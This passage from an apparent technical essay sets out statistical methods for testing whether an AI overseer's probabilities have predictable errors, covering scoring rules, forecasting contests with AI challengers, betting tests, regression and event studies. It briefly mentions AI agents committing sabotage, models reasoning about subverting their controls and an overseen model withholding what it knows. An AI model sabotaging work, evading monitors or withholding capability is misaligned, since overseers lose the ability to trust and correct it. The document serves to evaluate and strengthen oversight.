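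The *logarithmic score* is also proper, and it is more sensitive to errors about rare events. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose 2% of cases are bad but the overseer says 0.2%. Its average Brier score is only 1.7% worse than if it had said 2%, but its average logarithmic score is 29% worse. But a forecaster who answers 0% for something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so the tester has to set a lowest permitted probability.

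To reward challengers for finding errors, the tester can pay for each case

*K*[(*Y* − *p*)² − (*Y* − *q*)²],

where *K* is an amount of money. A challenger that copies *p* earns nothing. With *K* = $100, one that answers 30% on the reviewer's concurrent changes earns $41.25 for each flawed change and loses $8.75 for each sound one, for an average gain of $6.25. If it exaggerates and answers 60%, it loses $2.75 on average. Challengers should start with some money in their accounts, because one with nothing left to lose may as well gamble.

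A single prize for the best score undoes the incentive to report honest probabilities. Suppose 20 challengers all believe that an event has a 60% probability. If they all report 60%, they tie, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of the prize. If one of them reports 100% instead, it wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, but only the best actual score wins the prize. Over hundreds of cases, a challenger who always exaggerates will fall behind, so the temptation to exaggerate is weaker. It remains strong when the challengers are closely matched, or for anyone who is losing towards the end.

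The same applies to AI challengers trained by reinforcement learning. If only the winner of each round is rewarded, training will favour bold answers, and the developer may mistake the exaggeration for forecasting skill.

### The Good Judgment tournaments

The best-known forecasting contest of this type ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, asked five research teams the same questions about world affairs, nearly 500 over the four years. The teams had to submit a probability for each open question every day, and IARPA scored these forecasts with the Brier score. It wanted the teams to beat the average forecast of a control group by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth.

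One team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, from which the company Good Judgment later grew. The project randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to work alone, work in teams or trade in a prediction market, and gave some of them about an hour's training in probability. It called roughly the top 2% *superforecasters* and moved them into elite teams. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

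The project also found a predictable error in its own forecasts. The average of the volunteers' probabilities was usually too close to 50%. For example, events with an average forecast of 70% happened more than 70% of the time. Moving the averages away from 50%, which forecasters call *extremizing*, made them more accurate.

In 2014, Jonathan Baron and co-authors, several of them from the project, gave two reasons why averaged forecasts are too close to 50%. First, the probability scale has ends, so random mistakes pull the average towards the middle. Someone who should say 95% can be 20 points too low but at most 5 points too high. Second, each forecaster is cautious because she knows only part of the evidence, and averaging keeps that caution even though the group as a whole knows much more.

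An example with two forecasters shows the second reason. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and each forecaster has a different piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the evidence is independent, someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or about 84%, while the average of the two forecasts is still 70%.

A common formula for extremizing an average *p* is

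*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*).

This raises the odds to the power *a*. With *a* = 2, it turns 70% into 84%, as in the example. If both forecasters had relied on the same evidence, 70% would have been right, and *a* should be 1. Real groups usually fall in between, so researchers estimate *a* from past questions whose outcomes they know.

In the example with independent evidence, the average of 70% has an expected Brier score of about 0.152. Extremizing lowers it to 0.131. A challenger can make this correction using only the past averages and their outcomes, so it has an edge at the record level.

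Pavel Atanasov and co-authors compared the project's prediction market with its other participants' forecasts over two seasons, in which more than 2,400 participants forecast 261 events. The market's prices were more accurate than the simple average of the other participants' forecasts. But the teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market's prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the averages further from 50% to correct for being too close to it (extremizing). The researchers made all these changes together, so the improvement can't be attributed to extremizing alone.

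A developer who averages several AI overseers could run into the same error. If the overseers notice different problems in a piece of code, their average will probably not be confident enough. If they are copies of one model looking at the same evidence, extremizing is likely to make the average too confident. The developer should therefore estimate *a* from that panel's own record, and estimate it again whenever a member changes.

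### AI forecasters in late 2026

Until recently, the strongest available challengers for such a contest would have been human experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

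In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute could not statistically distinguish the accuracy of this system, or of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, from that of superforecasters.

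The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with models answering newer questions. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

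Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI forecasters ("bots") answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions the professionals had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. It then scored the two teams' combined forecasts against each other, with zero meaning a tie. The bots scored −1.25 per question, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier they had scored −20.03.

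Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was smaller still in the summer, at −0.26. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The evidence from ForecastBench and Metaculus suggests that the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on short-term questions about public events.

Beating a market price is harder. Dominus examined 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, nearly all from AI systems, and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus compared the forecasts with the market price on the due date, which was somewhat more accurate than the price the forecasters had seen. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to beating it.

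Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions and only matched the market. The system's explanations show why, since for one meeting it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

People can probably still find some errors in market prices. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races the day before the election, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would be ahead whichever way it went. The 16 races are weaker evidence than 16 independent events would be, because a national swing affects many races at once. In Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, superforecasters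 gave the winning Democrat a higher probability than the market did, but a general lean towards Democrats would have had the same effect.

Some AI companies claim much larger edges. One founder told the blog Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. Such stories are useful only as leads, because founders with losing systems have little reason to talk about them. Profits also depend on fees, bet size and trading speed, not just accuracy. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) stresses that forecast quality differs from portfolio returns. It finds the evidence from markets less favourable to AI, and cites one benchmark in which models lost money in simulated trading on past prices.

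### Choosing the challengers

AI challengers are now good enough that if they fail to outpredict the overseer, its developer should take that result seriously. They are also fast and cheap. When Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked an AI forecaster about the future of the common cold, it consulted 212 sources and answered in five minutes for $8, while human superforecasters can take weeks over a single question. At $8 each, 1,000 cases would cost $8,000.

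Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting flaws in software. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question how quickly AI forecasters get worse as questions move away from the traditional kind. Code review may suit them fairly well, because a tester can supply thousands of past cases. ForecastBench's strongest results for AI are on questions generated from data series, where a forecaster can look up how often something has happened before. A forecaster would have no such record for an overseer that judges unprecedented behaviour.

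A tester can check whether her challengers are able to find errors by planting one. She lowers the overseer's probabilities by ten percentage points for one kind of case and shows the challengers the altered figures. If they don't notice an error of that size, their failure to beat the real overseer is little evidence that it has no predictable errors.

Variety among the challengers probably helps. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models from different companies discuss cases in short messages until they agreed. In one study, the models rated 50 records of an AI agent's actions, 25 of which involved sabotage. On the sabotage cases, the agreed ratings had lower Brier scores than the average of their initial ratings.

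Because these scores cover only cases of sabotage, a group that became more suspicious of everything would also have improved. Greater suspicion probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the highest average rating for a harmless record rose only from 2.7 to 2.8 out of 10. In two other studies, on estimating quantities and reviewing papers, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups made up of copies of one model, and these groups did not benefit from discussion.

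But adding more challengers does not always help. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots did. A tester would do better to pool a few strong, dissimilar challengers, chosen for their results on separate cases. For the code reviewer, these might be the overseen model, a strong model from another company and an engineer who knows the payment software.

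### Who should run the contest

The developer of an overseer has the cases, the outcomes and the computing power, but it also benefits from a good result, so someone else should at least draw the cases, hold the locked files and publish the scores. Two leading developers have recently let outside assessors work inside their companies, which could make this practical.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong, and must be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems.

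Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest of these projects to a test of an overseer. Over six weeks, Transluce's staff will investigate how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study four subjects, including whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls, which bears directly on what an overseer could learn at the private level.

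Access on these terms has limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed OpenAI's approval for what it published.

Even an assessor with broad access may be unable to show its evidence. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR still had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

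A contest is easier to report under such restrictions because its main results, the Brier scores of the overseer and each challenger at each level, reveal very little about how a company builds its models. The assessor and the developer can agree beforehand to publish these scores whatever they turn out to be, along with the number of cases and the strings that lock the files. The developer could still keep the code and the model's reasoning confidential.

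The length of the visit also limits which outcomes the contest can use. If an outcome is whether engineers find a serious flaw within 90 days, a six-week visit ends before any case resolves, and a four-month visit leaves about a month to draw the cases and collect forecasts. An assessor with less time could use tasks that a machine can check, or lock the forecasts during the visit and return for the outcomes.

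## Deciding whether a measured edge is real

A challenger may get a better Brier score than the overseer by luck, and a challenger with a worse score may still have detected errors that the overseer missed. To find out whether the challenger has a real edge, a tester can check whether the overseer's errors correlate with the differences between the two models' forecasts.

### Regressing the errors on the disagreement

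A regression does this by fitting a straight line to the recorded cases:

*Y* − *p* = *a* + *b*(*q* − *p*) + error.

The left side is the residual, and *q* − *p* is how far the challenger's probability lies above or below the overseer's. The slope *b* is the share of this disagreement that shows up in the outcomes. If *b* = 0, the disagreement does not help predict the overseer's errors. If *b* = 1 and *a* = 0, the challenger's probabilities are right on average and the overseer should switch to them. If *b* = 0.5, the overseer should move halfway toward the challenger's probability. The constant *a* is the average error when the two agree, so an efficient overseer has both *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.

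Suppose a monitor gives every case a 10% chance of being bad, when the true rates are 18% in one half and 2% in the other. A challenger that states the true rates disagrees by +8 points in the riskier half, where the residuals average +0.08, and by −8 points in the safer half, where they average −0.08. Regressing the residuals on the disagreement therefore has a true intercept *a* of 0 and a true slope *b* of 1. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of *b* is about 0.11, and the 95% confidence interval will typically run from about 0.8 to 1.2. With 100 cases, it will typically run from about 0.3 to 1.7, which still excludes zero but gives little information about how far the monitor's probabilities should move.

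Economists have long used a simpler regression that needs no challenger. Mincer and Zarnowitz (*The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, 1969) regressed outcomes on the forecasts alone and tested whether the line had an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Most of the business forecasts they tested, which covered the American economy from 1953 to 1963, failed the test, largely because they were too low. The slopes were also below 1. In one set of forecasts of companies' spending on plant and equipment, the slope was about 0.6, so when the forecast was $1 billion higher, actual spending was only about $0.6 billion higher.

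For an overseer, this is a test at the record level. The monitor would pass it because it gives every case a 10% chance of being bad, and 10% of the cases are bad.

Other tests check whether one forecast *encompasses* a rival, meaning that adding the rival would not significantly improve its accuracy. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, examine three regressions that test this. One is the regression of *Y* − *p* on *q* − *p*, and the most general estimates separate weights for *p* and *q*. They show that the general version can give a rival no weight when the other two give it some.

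This can happen when the overseer is overconfident. Suppose it gives 5% to half the cases and 25% to the rest, while the true rates are 10% and 20%. A challenger that answers 15% every time will get *b* = 0.5, although its answers don't distinguish between cases and only pull the overseer's estimates towards the middle. Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression would show the same error without a challenger, since its slope would be 0.5. A tester who runs both regressions can tell whether the challenger's answers add information about individual cases or only correct the overseer's overconfidence.

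Whether one forecast encompasses another can depend on the formula used to combine them, as Clements and Harvey (2011) found in *Combining probability forecasts*. The tester should therefore choose the regression before she sees the outcomes.

### Betting against the overseer

The usual significance test for a regression assumes that the tester fixed the number of cases in advance. If she instead checks the results ten times at equal intervals and stops as soon as a 5% test looks significant, she has about a 19% chance of finding an edge when none exists. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to looking at whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data (cited in Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*).

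A betting test allows the tester to look as often as she likes. The challenger bets at the odds the overseer's probabilities imply, and large winnings count as evidence against the overseer. It works like this:

1. The challenger starts with $1 of play money.
2. It sees the overseer's probability *p* for a case and states its own probability *q* before anyone knows the outcome.
3. If the case turns out bad, the tester multiplies the challenger's wealth by *q*/*p*. If the case turns out sound, she multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*).
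4. The challenger carries its new wealth into the next case.

A challenger betting against the monitor might give each case in the riskier half an 18% chance of being bad. It then multiplies its wealth by 1.8 when a case is bad and by about 0.91 when it is sound. If it gives each case in the safer half a 2% chance, it multiplies its wealth by 0.2 when a case is bad and by about 1.09 when it is sound.

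If the overseer is efficient, the probability of a bad outcome really is *p*, even given everything the challenger knows. The expected multiplier is then

*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

This holds for any *q*, so no strategy can raise the challenger's expected wealth above $1. The challenger's wealth is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

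In 1939, the mathematician Jean Ville proved that a bettor in such a game has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 times the original stake. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*. Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20. The game is still fair, so the expected wealth is at most $1. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than 5%, the expected wealth would be more than 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible. The same argument gives at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100.

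*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) proposes reporting a bettor's winnings as the measure of evidence. It suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. The challenger's wealth is also a *likelihood ratio*. If the challenger has turned $1 into $20, the outcomes so far were 20 times as probable under the challenger's forecasts as under the overseer's. The logarithm of the wealth is the difference between their total logarithmic scores, so the contest already produces the data for this test.

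A challenger must avoid what Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm". If it answers 0% and the case turns out bad, its wealth falls to zero and stays there, however well it predicts later cases. The tester can prevent this by limiting how extreme *q* may be, as with the logarithmic score.

### How many cases each test needs

Wealth grows by multiplication, so it is easiest to follow through its logarithm. In the riskier half, a challenger that knows the monitor's true error rates gains an average of

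0.18 × ln 1.8 + 0.82 × ln(0.82/0.90) ≈ 0.029

in log wealth per case. In the safer half, the gain is about 0.051, so the average over both halves is about 0.040. Reaching 20 times the stake takes a gain of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which needs about 74 cases on average. The true average is a few cases higher because the last bet usually carries the wealth past $20. Luck matters a great deal in any one run, and a challenger that wants an 80% chance of getting there needs roughly 110 cases.

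Comparing Brier scores on the same cases takes much longer. The challenger's Brier score is better by 0.0064 on average, but the difference varies from case to case with a standard deviation of about 0.046. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary two-sided 5% test, the tester needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0463² / 0.0064² ≈ 410 cases.

74 and 410 differ partly because 74 is an average and 410 is the number needed for an 80% chance of success. The fairer comparison is between 110 and 410. Most of the remaining gap arises because the betting test checks whether the overseer's probabilities are wrong in a way the challenger can foresee, while the Brier comparison checks whether the challenger's probabilities are better than the overseer's.

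The regression makes the difference exact. When *a* = 0, the challenger's average gain in Brier score is

(2*b* − 1) × E[(*q* − *p*)²],

so the two are equally accurate when *b* = 0.5. The Brier comparison has to distinguish the true slope, 1, from 0.5, whereas a test of efficiency has to distinguish it from 0. The gap is half as wide in the Brier comparison, and halving a gap quadruples the number of cases needed to see it. Testing *b* = 0 by regression accordingly takes about 103 cases, a quarter of 410.

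| Overseer's probability | True rates in the two halves | Bettor's average time to reach 20 times the stake | Regression, 80% power | Brier comparison, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% and 2% | 74 cases | 103 cases | 410 cases |
| 1% | 1.8% and 0.2% | 807 cases | 1,206 cases | 4,825 cases |
| 10% | 12% and 8% | 1,340 cases | 1,758 cases | 7,033 cases |

If every rate is ten times lower, the bettor takes about eleven times as long to reach $20. In both versions, the bettor sees seven or eight bad cases on average before getting there, so the supply of bad cases is the main limit on the test. The bottom row shows an edge of 2 points, the tolerance in the code-review example. Detecting an edge that small by comparing Brier scores takes thousands of outcomes.

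A challenger that finds a real error but exaggerates it can lose its bets. Suppose the monitor's true rates are 14% and 6%, but the challenger still answers 18% and 2%. Then *b* = 0.5, the Brier scores tie, and the challenger's log wealth falls by about 0.007 per case. If it bet on 14% and 6% instead, its log wealth would rise by about 0.009 per case, and it would have 20 times its stake after about 330 cases.

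The tester doesn't need to know in advance how much the challenger exaggerates. She can split the $1 evenly between two accounts, using the challenger's stated probability to bet with one and the midpoint between *p* and *q* to bet with the other. If the overseer is efficient, the combined bets are still a fair game. If the first account loses nearly everything, the second must grow from 50 cents to $20, which takes about 405 cases. Ramdas and colleagues call this spreading of bets the *method of mixtures*.

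A developer who wants to know which of two overseers is better can use the method in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021), which lets them check the results after every outcome. Each check gives a confidence interval for the average difference in Brier score, and there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true difference. Unlike the standard Diebold-Mariano test, the method doesn't assume that the process behind the outcomes stays the same over time.

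Choe and Ramdas compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds were more accurate on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games, because the two sets of forecasts were so similar.

To test whether an edge exceeds the tolerance, the tester can calculate the average profit from buying a ticket at price *p* whenever *q* is above *p* and selling one whenever *q* is below *p*. A large betting score or a significant slope does not show that the edge is that large. Against the monitor, the profit averages 8 points per case, and after 1,000 cases the 95% interval would run from about 6.2 to 9.8 points. The whole interval is above a tolerance of 2 points, so the monitor would fail.

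### Cases that are not independent

All these sample sizes are right only if the cases are independent. Suppose a code reviewer judges 1,000 changes, 20 from each of 50 projects, and its errors within a project have a correlation of 0.1. Those 1,000 changes estimate its average error only as precisely as about 345 independent ones would. The tester should use standard errors that allow for clustering by project, or she may mistake one unusual project for a general pattern.

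Betting tests can also raise false alarms when outcomes are correlated. Suppose a programmer copies the same piece of code into ten changes, so that either all ten are flawed or none is. The overseer correctly gives each change a 10% probability of being flawed. If the challenger answers 18% for all ten before any outcome arrives, and the tester multiplies the results together, the challenger has a 10% chance of multiplying its wealth by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Ville's inequality allows at most a 5% chance of a false alarm at a multiple of just 20.

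The multiplication is valid only if each *p* is still right given the outcomes of the earlier bets. After one copy proves flawed, the right probability for the others is 100%. The remedy is to divide the challenger's wealth among the ten changes, bet each part separately and add up the results. This averages the bets, which Ramdas and colleagues explain is valid even when their outcomes depend on each other.

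### Many challengers and many patterns

If 20 challengers with no real edge each take an independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have an edge. Shafer describes the same problem in terms of betting, where a scientist who stakes $1 on each of 20 tests and wins $20 on the last one has only got her money back.

The tester can deal with this by judging the challengers' average wealth. Suppose one of the 20 bets using the monitor's true error rates and the others lose everything. For the average to reach $20, that challenger must turn its $1 into $400. This takes about 148 cases, twice as many as it would need alone, because ln 400 is twice ln 20. The number of cases needed therefore grows slowly as challengers are added, if at least one of them predicts the monitor's errors well.

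The tester can multiply the results of successive contests on new cases. A challenger that triples its money in one contest, doubles it in the next and quadruples it in a third has multiplied its stake by 24, even though no single contest was convincing. The product must cover every contest the challenger entered, including those in which it lost money.

She could look for the best of many challengers with *model confidence sets*, which keep every forecaster that might still be the best. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) adapts the method to data that arrive over time and tests it on forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

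Searching for patterns in the overseer's errors leads to the same difficulty on a larger scale, as the search for patterns in share returns has shown. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *... and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, catalogued 316 factors that researchers had proposed to explain why some shares earn more than others. The usual standard for a discovery is a *t-ratio* (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 2. Because researchers had tried so many factors, Harvey and colleagues argued that a new one should have a t-ratio above 3, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. They also pointed out that nobody knows how many factors researchers tested but never published.

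Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, disagrees with Harvey and colleagues and argues that they treated "insignificant" as if it meant "false". Most of his estimates imply that at least 75% of the findings are true. Similarly, a pattern in an overseer's errors with a t-ratio of 2.5 may fall short of the higher threshold, but that doesn't give the developer grounds to declare it harmless, so the sensible response is to collect more cases.

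An AI challenger could easily try 5,000 patterns overnight. Even if none of them is real, about 230 will have t-ratios beyond 2 in either direction, and about 13 will have t-ratios beyond 3. Keeping the chance of even one false discovery below 5% would require a threshold of about 4.4. This threshold comes from the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of patterns, and which Harvey and colleagues consider too strict. A large edge can still clear it without a very large number of cases. The monitor's 8-point edge would have an 80% chance of clearing 4.4 with about 360 cases, compared with 103 for the ordinary test.

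Harvey and colleagues would set a lower threshold for a factor that comes from a theory than for one found by searching through data. If engineers know that a code reviewer never runs tests with several threads, they have a reason to expect errors on concurrent code before they look at the results. The tester should write down such reasons in advance and log every pattern anyone tries, because she needs the log to decide how strict to be. Patterns also overlap, since long changes tend to touch many files. *Lucky Factors* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) proposes a method for selecting among many candidates that allows for this kind of dependence.

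### Patterns that only hindsight can find

Even a pattern that passes a strict test may not have been predictable at the time. Martin and Nagel (2022) prove this in *Market efficiency in the age of big data* for the market mentioned earlier, where investors make the best possible use of past data to learn how companies' characteristics affect their cash flows.

The investors start with correct beliefs about how large the effects are likely to be, update them by Bayes' rule and don't mind risk, so the right price is the expected cash flow. This removes the joint-hypothesis problem. A researcher later collects the returns and tests whether the characteristics predicted them.

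Martin and Nagel show that, as the numbers of companies and characteristics grow in proportion, the probability that a researcher rejects market efficiency approaches 1. In their simulations with 1,000 companies and more than 500 characteristics, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time rejected efficiency more than 90% of the time. This happened even after the simulated investors had learned from four periods of data, each representing about a decade.

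The pattern really is in the returns, so the researcher has made no statistical mistake. The investors had so many effects to learn from limited data that they were bound to misjudge some, and only the later returns show which ones.

An AI overseer that weighs hundreds of features of a code change is in a similar position. A challenger that fits a model to the overseer's errors over the past year may find strong patterns even if the overseer learned as much as anyone could from its data.

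We can tell the two possibilities apart by checking whether the edge holds on cases that weren't used to find it. Martin and Nagel prove that if the researcher uses one period's estimates to choose shares in another period, she makes no profit on average. In their simulations, however, she profits on new data if the investors give the evidence too little weight.

Martin and Nagel found much stronger patterns in actual share prices when they looked at the data used to fit their model than when they looked at new data. They predicted each American share's next return from its returns over the previous ten years. Fitted to five decades of data, the model picked up several well-known patterns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. When they made each prediction using only earlier data, the patterns were much weaker, and in recent years they had practically disappeared.

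The tester should let challengers search old cases freely, then have them commit to the rule they found before applying it to new cases. Setting aside some of the old cases is a weaker check because researchers may already have seen the data they set aside, as Harvey and colleagues note. A betting test uses fresh cases automatically, provided the challenger states *q* before anyone knows the outcome. Cases are no longer fresh once a developer has used them to repair the overseer.

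A good result on one month of fresh cases may still be misleading. In Martin and Nagel's model, the researcher's strategy earns zero profit only on average across all the ways history could have gone. In any one history, investors' remaining misjudgements may favour the strategy for a whole period, so an ordinary t-test on that period's returns is unreliable. An edge that persists over several separate periods is much better evidence.

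If an edge disappears on new cases, luck is a more likely explanation for an overseer than for a market. Timmermann and Granger point out that stable price patterns tend to disappear once many investors discover and trade on them, so a pattern that fades may still have been real. Trading doesn't remove an overseer's errors, so a real error should still appear in new cases unless the developer has changed the overseer or the mix of cases has shifted.

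### When no challenger finds an edge

If every challenger fails, the overseer may be efficient, or the challengers may have been too weak or the cases too few. Shafer makes this point about bets that lose money. A loss shows only that this particular bet was poor, and the right response may be to try a different bet.

He also suggests calculating beforehand what a bet could achieve if the bettor were right, which he calls its *implied target*. For a challenger that knows the true rates, the target is e raised to the power of its expected gain in log wealth. With an edge of 8 points on each of 20 cases, the target is only 2.2 times the stake, so 20 cases are too few to show whether the edge is real. With an edge of 2 points, the target is still only about 9 times the stake after 1,000 cases. A challenger with an edge right at the tolerance would probably fail to reach 20 times the stake, and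 the developer would be wrong to report that the overseer had passed.

It is more informative to report the largest edge that the data still allow. Suppose a challenger's average profit over 1,000 fresh cases is 0.5 points, where the overseer gave every case 10%. The profit on a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the standard error of the average is about 0.95 points. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

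0.5 + 1.645 × 0.95 ≈ 2.1 points.

This limit is just above a tolerance of 2 points, so the overseer has not yet passed, even though the challenger found no significant edge. If the challenger's true average profit is zero, the tester needs about 1,390 cases to have an 80% chance of getting a limit below 2 points.

She can also calculate a limit that stays valid no matter how often she checks it. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) shows how to do this for the average of any quantity that stays within known bounds. For each possible value of the average profit, an imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the true value is lower. The tester rules out every value against which the bettor has reached $20. With well-chosen stakes and a true profit of zero, ruling out an average profit of 2 points takes about 1,370 cases on average. *Li,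 Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) reviews this method alongside two others.

With several challengers, the tester can calculate a limit for each and report the highest. If she fixed the list in advance, she doesn't need to correct for the number of challengers. The limit for the challenger with the largest true edge has only a 5% chance of being too low, and the reported limit is at least as high. The result covers only the listed challengers and the strategies they used. It can't rule out an edge that a stronger model would find, or one that the overseen model withheld.

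An average can hide a large error on a rare type of case, so the tester should also calculate a separate limit for each type of work the overseen model can choose to produce. But if the overseer gives a probability of 10% to each case of some type and the tester has only 100 of them, the limit will be about 5 points even when the challenger makes no profit.

When failures are very rare, a limit on the overseer's error can be small in percentage points even if the overseer is wrong by a large factor. Suppose the overseer gives each of 1,000 approved changes a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, and engineers check them all and find none. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no flaws. The data are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, three times the overseer's estimate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 changes with no flaws.

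## Testing how the overseer responds to new information

All the tests so far require known outcomes, which can take years. A tester can learn something much sooner by giving the overseer new evidence and recording the change in its probability, called a *revision*. An efficient overseer has already made any revision that could be predicted from its own information, so the direction of its revisions is as unpredictable as the direction of its errors. The residual, *Y* − *p*, is the final revision, which happens when the outcome becomes known.

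The Alignment Research Center's principle of unpredictable errors places a similar requirement on an estimator's expectations about its own estimates. The tests below measure the revisions the overseer actually makes.

### How economists measure a response to news

An *event study* compares what happened around the date of a piece of news with what one would have expected without the news. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) illustrates the method with 600 quarterly earnings announcements from 1989 to 1993, 20 from each of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial index.

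An announcement is news only if it differs from what investors expected, and MacKinlay used the average analyst's forecast to represent their expectations. He counted earnings more than 2.5% above the forecast as good news (189 announcements), earnings more than 2.5% below it as bad news (238), and the other 173 as no news. He then took these steps:

1. Choose an *event window*, the days on which to look for a response. His ran from 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after it.
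2. Choose an *estimation window* for learning how the share usually behaves. He used the 250 trading days before the event window, so that the announcement could not affect the estimate.
3. Calculate the *normal return* for each day in the event window. MacKinlay fitted a straight line relating the share's return to the whole market's return, and read the normal return off this line.
4. Subtract the normal return from the actual return to get the *abnormal return*. If a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and it rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 1.8%.
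5. Average the abnormal returns over all the announcements in a group, and add up the daily averages to get the response over several days.
6. Divide the result by its standard error to get the test statistic, a t-ratio with the usual threshold of about 2.

| Average abnormal return | Good news | No news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the announcement | +0.965% | −0.091% | −0.679% |
| Standard error | 0.104 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
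| Test statistic | 9.28 | −0.93 | −6.93 |
| Next day | +0.251% | −0.008% | −0.204% |
| Total for the 19 days after that | +0.160% | −0.192% | +0.485% |

An efficient market would produce the large first-day response, because the news was new. MacKinlay thinks the second-day response probably comes from companies that announced after the market had closed.

The last row is the relevant one for efficiency. If shares with good news had kept rising for weeks, anyone who read the announcement could have bought them the next evening and profited from this later *drift*. The totals for good and bad news have standard errors of about 0.45 and 0.43 percentage points, so neither differs significantly from zero. If anything, the shares with bad news recovered a little.

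Prices also moved before the announcements. Over the previous 20 days, shares of companies that would announce good news gained 1.0%, and shares of those that would announce bad news lost 0.86%. MacKinlay reads this as the market gradually learning what the companies would announce. Investors could not have traded on this pattern, because nobody could have sorted the companies into these groups in advance.

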